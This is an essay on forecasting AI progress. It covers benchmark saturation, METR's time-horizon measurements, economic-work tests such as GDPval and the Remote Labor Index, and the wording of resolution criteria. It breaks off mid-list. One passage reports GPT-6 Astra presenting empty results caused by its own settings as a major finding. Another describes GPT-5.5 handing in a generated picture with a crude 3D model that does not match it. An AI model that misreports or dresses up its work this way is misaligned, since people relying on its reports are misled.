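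On *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, the five models listed earlier range from 95.6% to 97.8% on single attempts, which gives an index of about 0.84. On the strict score, which requires 16 correct answers per family of questions, they range from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the index is roughly 0.48. The test is saturated on the first score but not on the second, so stricter grading can sometimes keep a test useful for longer without new questions.

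The index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Five models tied at 30% get the same index as five tied at 99%. The difference matters a lot to forecasters, because a record of 30% can still rise.

### Which tests last

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them chosen because AI developers or researchers use them widely. They found high saturation in 29, and in 14 of those the index was at least 0.9. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the effect of age was not statistically significant in this comparison. The figure for new benchmarks is more worrying for forecasters because they usually write questions about recent tests.

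The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends on a debatable choice. To stop a few huge benchmarks from distorting the results, the researchers calculated the standard error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n, so one with 500 questions counts as having about 22. If the best score on that benchmark is 97% and the fifth-best is 95%, its saturation index is 0.89. Using all 500 questions would lower the index to 0.07. When the researchers used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though their order hardly changed. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

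Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, since scores of 97% and 95% on a test with 50,000 questions would give an index of only 0.31. But a larger test can also detect smaller differences between models, so writing more questions is good advice.

Several common precautions made no clear difference. Benchmarks that require free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, with around 30 of each in the study. The study also found no benefit from keeping questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to last longer, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

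Having experts write or select the questions was the most promising precaution. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few old ones, including the ARC-AGI puzzles, still showed differences between the best models. The researchers caution that age may also explain some of the difference in saturation.

The table shows how quickly scores rose on five well-known benchmarks. The scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, come from Epoch AI.

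| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% (August 2021) | 69.6% (June 2023) | 22 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 35% (July 2023) | 87% (July 2025) | 24 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (August 2024) | 97.0% (September 2026) | 25 months |
| Cybench | 35% (late 2024) | 82% (late 2025) | About 12 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 38% (spring 2026) | 97.6% (September 2026) | About 6 months |

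Memorized answers may account for part of the rise on SWE-bench Verified. The fastest rise was on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

### A ten-year question on a three-year test

Suppose the best score on a new test is 10%, and two forecasters disagree about how fast it will rise. Anna thinks the odds of solving a typical problem will double every 4 months, and Ben thinks they will double every 8. The numbers are invented, but odds that double at a steady rate produce the S-shaped rise common on benchmarks.

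| Time from now | Anna's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 24% |
| 3 years | 98% | 72% |
| 5 years | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10 years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Anna expects progress to be twice as fast as Ben does, and a question about the score in one or three years would show who was right. But on a test with 500 problems, their ten-year forecasts both round to 500 out of 500. If the question is whether AI will reach 90% within ten years, both will answer YES with near certainty and get an excellent accuracy score. Asking when AI will reach 90% would still separate them, because Anna expects it after 25 months and Ben after 51.

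Something like this happened with MATH, where AI had passed the middle of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026 by June 2022.

There may also be no recent score to settle the question. Akhtar and colleagues found that many leaderboards are out of date and leave out new models. Developers have little reason to keep running a test on which every model gets 98%, so a resolver in 2036 might have to rely on a score from 2029 or annul the question.

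One remedy is to link many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* because most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long-run trends. A single test also can't distinguish between models that are far too weak for it, since they all score 0%. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and a statistical model can put all the scores on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way, but its units have no everyday meaning, so it is hard to know what an AI system that scored 169 could do.

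### A scale measured in hours

METR's time horizon uses an easily understood unit, the time a person needs for a task. It also has no fixed maximum, because a task can always be longer.

METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For the 29% of tasks with no usable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The AI system then attempts each task several times.

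The curve that METR fits to the results has two parameters, the system's 50% time horizon h and the slope b, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length t, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × d)), where d = log₂(h / t)

Here d is the number of doublings by which the horizon exceeds the task's length. When the two are equal, d is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR's software finds the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Similar tasks belong to families, and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

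Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so d is −2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%.

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

With a slope b of 0.6, an 80% chance requires e^(b × d) = 4, so d is about 2.31. The 80% horizon is therefore two hours halved 2.31 times, or about 24 minutes. With a slope of 1.2, it would be 54 minutes.

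A model's success rate on individual tasks as long as its 50% horizon can be far above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on 90-minute to three-hour tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon. METR explains that the curve has only two parameters, too few to fit both ends separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

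Failures on easy tasks can also lengthen a model's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the curve fitted to its results and so raised its predicted success on very long tasks. To test this, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

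### Running out of long tasks

The scale has no upper limit, but METR's tasks only go up to a certain length. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

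Opus 4.6 nearly exhausted the new collection within weeks. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A question with a 10-hour threshold would have resolved YES and one with a 15-hour threshold would have resolved NO, though the data were compatible with either answer to each.

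There are so few hard tasks that a handful can change the result a lot. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR found that excluding them lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, so the skill is probably real, but the horizon depends heavily on whether METR includes them.

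The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, just as the top score on a leaderboard is more likely to be lucky. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out no change or a reduction as large as 60%.

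On May 8, 2026, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview, along with its notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It did not publish another update until November 20. Nguyen and Fithian describe the plot as ending in May, and in August METR still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon. If horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, they would have grown about 3.5-fold between the two updates. The trader who recommended betting on "n/a" was wrong about the three-hour question, but there would have been no current measurement to settle similar questions due in the autumn.

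### Past results that changed

METR's revisions also changed the horizons of models it had already measured. The figures below are METR's 50% horizons before and after the January revision.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
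| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It had also moved to different testing software, which made only a small difference. A question on whether GPT-5 had a horizon of at least three hours would have resolved NO in December 2025 and YES in February 2026.

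METR made another correction on March 3. Its software had penalized steep slopes when fitting curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. According to METR, removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. It generally raised 80% horizons, so whether the correction helped or hurt a bettor could have depended on which horizon the bet used.

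### Longer tasks

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new collection includes much longer tasks than the old one. He cites The Information for the main results, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

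At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year. If METR could now measure tasks 16 times longer than before, horizons would outgrow the added range in four doublings, or about 14 months. Over five years, horizons would grow about 100,000-fold from today's 40 hours or so. To settle a question due then, METR would need tasks that take one person about 2,000 years of full-time work.

Timing people on even much shorter tasks takes a lot of work. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task. If METR wanted 30 160-hour tasks, four attempts at each would take 19,200 hours, or nearly ten years of one person's work. This may be why so few of the long tasks in the January collection had measured human times.

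Cotra raises the deeper problem that very long tasks may not be single tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. An hour of debugging is hard to divide, since each step depends on the one before. But a company would normally split a year-long software project into separate pieces for several people.

If every large project breaks down into pieces of 80 hours or less, then AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some planning the work and others carrying it out. Their time horizon would then jump from 80 hours to unlimited, and thresholds of 200 or 1,000 hours would mean very little. Cotra doubts that dividing work this way will fully succeed, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. She mentions a colleague's proposal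 to measure how long a task takes a large team rather than one person, which would put less weight on work that is long only because one person is doing it.

### Trends and levels

The revisions raise the question of how much METR's result depends on its choice of method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more attention to the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

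The growth rate is more reliable because many errors affect all the models alike. If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, who finished them faster than others would have. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

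Failed human attempts are another source of error. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so if half the people give up on a task, the average reflects the faster or more skilled half. Counting failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which roughly cancels the 30% reduction that METR thinks might come from correcting for noisy task lengths.

An error in the level matters more when the deadline is closer. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. That would hardly affect a forecast that AI will reach some horizon in the early 2030s, but it could easily change the answer to a question about the end of this year.

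The three-hour question from the beginning is an example. The record stood at 1.5 hours in April 2026, but in March METR had found that other reasonable curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100%. With a different curve, the record might already have been close to three hours before forecasters answered.

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They used results from 26 AI systems to estimate each task's difficulty, and found that it hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures they tried, their method was better than METR's at predicting results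 on unseen tasks, which is a good reason to prefer it.

They found that some horizons in the 2-to-15-minute range fall outside METR's confidence intervals, but they don't dispute the exponential growth. They also gave each system an ability score that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons, so METR's plot may be a good record of growing ability even where its hours and minutes are wrong.

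The finding matters for future thresholds because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should follow a straight line for longer tasks. A small improvement in AI could raise the horizon from 50 to 500 hours if difficulty hardly rises over that range, but even a large improvement might barely raise it if difficulty rises steeply.

Even when a trend is stable, forecasters also have to choose which starting year to measure it from. METR calculated doubling times from three starting years. The last column of the table shows the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, extended at each of those rates.

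| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Implied horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

Cotra faced this choice in January 2026. She started from the long-run trend, allowed for some acceleration, and forecast a median horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought it would be over 100 hours. The November figure of about a work week, or 40 hours, is near the top of her original range and well below her revised guess. It is closest to the trend since 2023. But it is approximate, comes from a different set of tasks, and may not describe the best model at the end of December.

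Forecasters who extend the trend must choose its shape as well as its speed. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. With the newer data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable growth models fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

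## Whether high scores mean AI can do the work

Someone who predicted METR's time horizon for 2030 exactly could still be wrong about what AI will be able to do in an ordinary office. Several groups have tried to measure this more directly with tests built from paid work, but GPT-5.2 scored very differently on two of the best known. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, it did at least as well as a human professional 71% of the time (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*). On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, GPT-5.2's best score was 2.5% (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*).

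### Office tasks and freelance projects

For GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to use a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a quote for a customer. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

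Scale Labs and a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, made the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed through the freelancing website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, which the freelancer reported took 60 hours. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as meeting the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

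Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI covered both tests and APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Where they come from | Experts wrote them | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
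| Who grades the work | Human experts | Human experts | An AI model with a checklist |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The length of the projects probably isn't the main reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken to do them, and found that AI did no worse on the long ones. METR's method, which relies on longer tasks being harder, therefore doesn't work on this test. Models can't yet do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

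The kind of work seems to matter more. Evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result of a freelance project, so the index includes a lot of animation, product design and architecture. GDPval mostly asks for text and office documents, which language models are much better at. In the first runs of the index, models also had only an hour per project and little of the right software. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the organizers added software and allowed much more time.

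Counting ties doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-5.2's 71% on GDPval consists of 50% wins and 21% ties, but the index also counts work that is only as good as the freelancer's.

A forecast that AI would match professionals on most paid computer work by early 2026 would have been correct if judged by GDPval and badly wrong if judged by the index. Brand and Burnham point out that both names overstate what the benchmarks measure. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out any project that requires talking to the client. GDPval tasks come with all the relevant information, while an office worker often has to find out what the boss wants, look through old files and remember company policy.

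Brand and Burnham still expect higher scores on these tests to go along with more useful AI. They compare the tests to SWE-bench Verified, which covers a small part of a programmer's job. They think that if AI did nearly everything on all three tests, people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, but would still have jobs to do.

The automation rate also gives cheap and expensive projects equal weight. The median project cost the client $200, and all 240 together cost about $144,000, so the cheaper half cost at most $24,000 in total. An AI that completed only those would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most 17% of the money. Scale Labs reports dollars earned separately, and a forecaster who cares about the economy might prefer that measure.

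GDPval has its own problems as a source for long-run questions. More than half of its tasks involve web research, and web pages disappear. About 5% are set at a time that has now passed. For example, one asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened. Artificial Analysis also runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with one another rather than with people. Anyone writing a question about "the GDPval score" would have to specify the version.

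### Thirty-five passes out of 218

In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 set a record on the Remote Labor Index. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave its score as 16.1%, up from the best system's 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. But the evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

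A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means that 35 passed. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 of the missing projects, its score would have been 35 out of 240, or 14.6%. If it had passed them all, the score would have been 23.8%.

Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether any AI would reach 15% on the index by the end of July. The question would resolve YES if the rate were calculated only over the projects that people graded, but NO if the missing projects counted as failures. A resolver who thinks an incomplete test has no valid score would annul the question or wait. The phrase "an automation rate of at least 15%" is consistent with all three decisions, and most question writers would not have thought to choose among them.

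YES is very probably the right answer about Fable 5 itself. The model needed 36 passes out of 240 to reach 15%, which meant just one more pass from the 22 missing projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the center said these projects covered the different fields and levels of difficulty evenly. If Fable 5 had a 16% chance on each, its chance of passing at least one was about 98%.

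Counting missing projects as failures still makes sense in other cases. A developer that runs its own test could leave out the tasks its model is bad at, and counting them as failures removes the incentive to do so. Here the government's decision caused the gap, so nobody had that opportunity.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs both now list the score as 15.8%, still the highest on the index. That would be consistent with 38 passes out of 240, including three from the 22 that were missing earlier. A question with a 15% threshold would resolve YES on either score, but one with a 16% threshold would have resolved YES in early July and would resolve NO now.

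The number of projects behind each score is slightly uncertain. Scale Labs says the index's scores come from 230 private projects and the other 10 are public examples. But Opus 4.8's listed score of 8.33% matches 20 passes out of 240, and no whole number of passes out of 230 gives that percentage. Each project accounts for about 0.4 percentage points, so the discrepancy would matter only for a very close result.

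### What changed between 2.5% and 15.8%

Better models were only part of the change. In the first runs, a system could spend up to $30 on a project. By July 2026 it had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The organizers also added a second AI agent that criticizes the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. They say this improved the results.

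These changes help show what AI can do with good tools. Measuring how fast models are improving would require running an older model in the new setup, and Opus 4.6, which held the previous record of 4.2%, would be a good choice. The new setup can't explain the whole increase, though, because Opus 4.8 also used it and got only about half of Fable 5's score.

Human grading makes the index slow and expensive to run, so the organizers built an AI judge. They adjusted it until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as human graders had, and then tried it on two newer models.

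| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

A resolver who relied on the AI judge would conclude that both models had passed 15%, when neither had come close. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a resolver could more safely use it to settle which model is best than whether a model has passed a threshold.

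One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the model in the right program and look around to notice the mismatch, and current AI systems are bad at that.

Human evaluators are not perfect either. Scale Labs reports that they agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was good enough, but this is weak evidence that they share a standard, because almost everything failed in the early runs. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will become a better test as more work passes.

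### Whether the economic tests measure something separate

A 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, cited in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. Just 16% used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when comparing models, so for most of them a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference or chance.

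Zhu tested whether benchmarks of economic work measure an ability that other benchmarks miss. The study used scores on twelve benchmarks from 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, covered economic work, and the other eight covered areas such as academic knowledge and following instructions.

Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying abilities that could produce such correlations. By the rule set in advance, one general ability was enough, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group.

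A second test had a different result. Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, first with a single general factor and then with three factors. Three factors predicted slightly better, reducing the error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. But three factors also predicted the non-economic benchmarks better, and one factor did better when the prediction method was based on decision trees. The economic benchmarks seem to measure a little that one general score misses, but not a distinct ability to do paid work.

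Forecasters who can predict general benchmark scores can therefore already predict fairly well which models will do well on GDPval. They still can't tell from this what the scores will mean, because two tests can have a perfect rank correlation even if the best model gets 74% on the first and 4% on the second.

Two things that both rise over time can also look connected when they are not. Release dates accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor, because newer models do better on nearly everything. AI's share of work hours has also risen over the past few years, as have many things unrelated to AI. To show that a test tracks usefulness, researchers would have to find that, among models released around the same time, those with higher scores are more useful. Zhu compared tests with other tests and did not measure what models achieve in workplaces.

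### When people grade the whole result

Code that passes SWE-bench's automatic tests may still be hard to read or fit badly with the rest of the project. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes METR's study of this problem as a "cautionary follow-up" to its work on time horizons. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, over code quality and broken conventions.

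If that rate held for every model, one that scored 80% would write code that a maintainer would accept for about 40% of problems. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because maintainers also reject changes written by people. A rejected change may also need only a few minutes of tidying, so the AI may still have done most of the work.

The emptysqua.re review says the most important question about a month-long task is whether the answer can be checked automatically. If it can, the review expects language models to succeed half the time within five years. In real software work, according to the review, it is often unclear what counts as correct and nobody is there to check.

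METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside AI companies. Agents there completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgment or guessing what an opponent would do.

In November, METR added tasks that depend on judgment to its tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

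But according to the same report, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can pass without being one METR would want to use. A question on whether AI would meet METR's standard might then resolve YES even though a question on whether METR's staff would find an AI's design useful would resolve NO. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

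Epoch AI tested models directly on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every result.

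For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about what those models can do, so anyone who relied on the report would have been worse off than with no report.

Partial scores can make it hard to tell how far a model is from finishing a job and how soon it might do so. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each. It meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. If its chance on each rises to 95%, it meets all ten 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but a score for finished jobs can still stay near zero for years and then rise quickly. A forecaster who extended the Remote Labor Index in a straight line from its early results would have missed such a rise.

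Comparing METR's results with the 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks gives a rough estimate of the gap between tests and real work. The best models have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's newest tasks. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, METR's curve would predict about 90% success on a three-hour task.

A success rate of 46% on three-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of a little under three hours. Reaching 40 hours from there takes about four doublings, or 14 months at METR's latest pace. By this estimate, AI does OpenAI's real tasks about as well as it did METR's test tasks a little over a year earlier. The true gap could be much smaller or larger, because the two organizations measure success and task length differently and OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the AI.

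### Messy work or slow adoption

There are two main explanations for why AI does so well on tests but has changed most workplaces so little. One is that scores overstate what AI can do, because real work is messier than tests. The other is that AI can already do much of the work, but people have been slow to use it. These explanations lead to very different forecasts. If slow adoption is the problem, AI could transform office work over the next decade even if models stopped improving.

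How much we should expect people to use AI depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose a job takes an employee 10 hours, checking an AI's attempt takes 2 hours, and the employee has to redo the whole job if the attempt fails. If AI succeeds with probability p, the expected time is 2 + 10(1 − p) hours. At GDPval's 74%, that is 4.6 hours, less than half the original time. At the Remote Labor Index's 15.8%, it is 10.4 hours, slightly more than without AI.

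So firms that don't use AI are missing an opportunity if most office work resembles GDPval, but they are right to wait if most of it resembles the index. Cost is another reason to wait on work like the index's. If every project in the index used Fable 5's full $150, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the freelancers charged about $600 on average. Someone would also have to review about six results to find one good one.

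Supporters of the slow-adoption explanation can reply that people can use AI without delegating whole jobs to it. A designer can have AI draft ten logos and then fix the best one. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, which looks more like people reorganizing work around AI than like AI taking it over. Reorganizing takes time, and tests of whole projects don't measure the value of AI's help with parts of them. Supporters can also cite Bick and colleagues' finding that AI use is uneven even among people who do the same tasks.

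Each explanation predicts different things that researchers could look for.

| Observation | If scores overstate ability | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| A model attempts a random sample of a firm's real tasks | Most attempts fail | Most attempts pass |
| A firm keeps the same model for several years | Use levels off soon | Use keeps growing |
| A much better model comes out | Use rises quickly | Use hardly changes at first |
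| Firms that are keen on AI and know it well | They still hand over few whole jobs | They hand over most jobs that models pass in tests |

The best test would combine the first observation with a record of how much the firm then uses AI. The firm would give a model the same files and tools as its employees, and the people who need the results would judge the work without knowing whether an employee or the model did it. If they accepted most of the model's work but the firm still gave AI few such tasks a year later, slow adoption would be the better explanation. If they rejected most of it, the high scores elsewhere would have been misleading. The firm would have to choose the tasks at random, because picking those with clear instructions would give the test the same limitation as GDPval.

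The evidence so far comes mostly from firms that are keen on AI, and at those firms it supports the first explanation. OpenAI's researchers have strong reasons to use their own agents, but the agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. At Epoch AI, the use of AI closely tracked what it could do. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. People still do the tasks on which the best models score 65%.

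Removing the chart task also lowered the score. The 65% is an average over five kinds of work, and it would have been about 71% if charts had stayed in as a sixth kind with full marks. AI will always score below 100% on a test that drops each task once AI can do it, even in a firm where AI does more of the work every year.

Ordinary firms are different, because many of their employees have never tried AI on most of their tasks. Both explanations probably apply there: slow adoption for small tasks that AI already does well, and messy work for whole jobs. The second row of the table shows a way to tell the two apart without new grading. Open-weight models don't change after release, so a firm that runs one on its own computers can see whether employees are still finding new uses for it two years later.

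## How to write a criterion that holds

Even experienced question writers produce questions that nobody can settle. In early 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament for forecasting bots, which are AI systems that research a question and submit a probability automatically. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, or 9%.

Metaculus doesn't give the reasons for most of these, but extra readers seem to help. Ten professional forecasters also answered 100 of the questions, picked largely at random, and had three days to discuss each one. Metaculus dropped one of those 100, for ambiguity, and 29 of the other 227, a gap too large to be luck. The professionals may have noticed faults early enough for someone to fix them, or Metaculus may have checked those questions more carefully.

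Ordinary words that look precise can still be ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would sell food made from cultured meat for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, or as selling something "regularly", and the dispute went to an arbiter.

Automated systems write questions about as well as people do, at least for short-term questions about the news. Bosse and colleagues estimated a 4% annulment rate for their own company's system. Metaculus's usual rate is 8%, which is within the estimate's 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the system's questions judged 8% of them too flawed to settle. All the questions came due within about three months, and none of the 12 topic groups was AI.

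The same system settles questions with about 95% accuracy, but it is bad at recognizing questions that have no answer. It annulled five of the 1,499 questions, whereas a 4% rate would mean nearly 60. The main model tended to accept a search result without checking whether the rule allowed that source. An automated resolver can therefore give a wrong answer to a broken question, which is worse for forecasters than annulling it.

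### When the source stops or changes

A fallback clause is the part of a rule that applies if the first source fails. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to plan for a source that stops publishing. Metaculus' sample rule for a question on US unemployment claims uses the last figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and, if that is unavailable, accepts an article in *The New York Times*. This fallback is better than none, but two articles could give different figures.

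A clause that relies on an AI benchmark should name an independent organization whose score will count and a test to use if the benchmark is replaced. For example, the clause could use Epoch AI's score, then Vals AI's if Epoch AI has none, and the developer's own score only if neither has run the model. If the order isn't set in advance, the resolver will choose between the scores after seeing them.

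The successor test needs its own threshold, since 75% may be much harder to reach on it than on the old test. Scores from models tested on both provide a way to convert the old threshold. Suppose three models scored 60%, 70% and 80% on the old test and 20%, 30% and 40% on the new one. The 75% threshold then becomes 35%. If memorized answers had inflated the old scores, the converted threshold would be too low, so the clause should exclude models with known contamination from the conversion.

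Missing data need a different rule. METR published no new time horizons between May 8 and November 20, 2026. Suppose a question had a deadline of September 30. There are three obvious ways to settle it:

- **Use the last figure before the deadline.** The resolver would rely on a number almost five months old, during which horizons had probably more than doubled. This favors NO.
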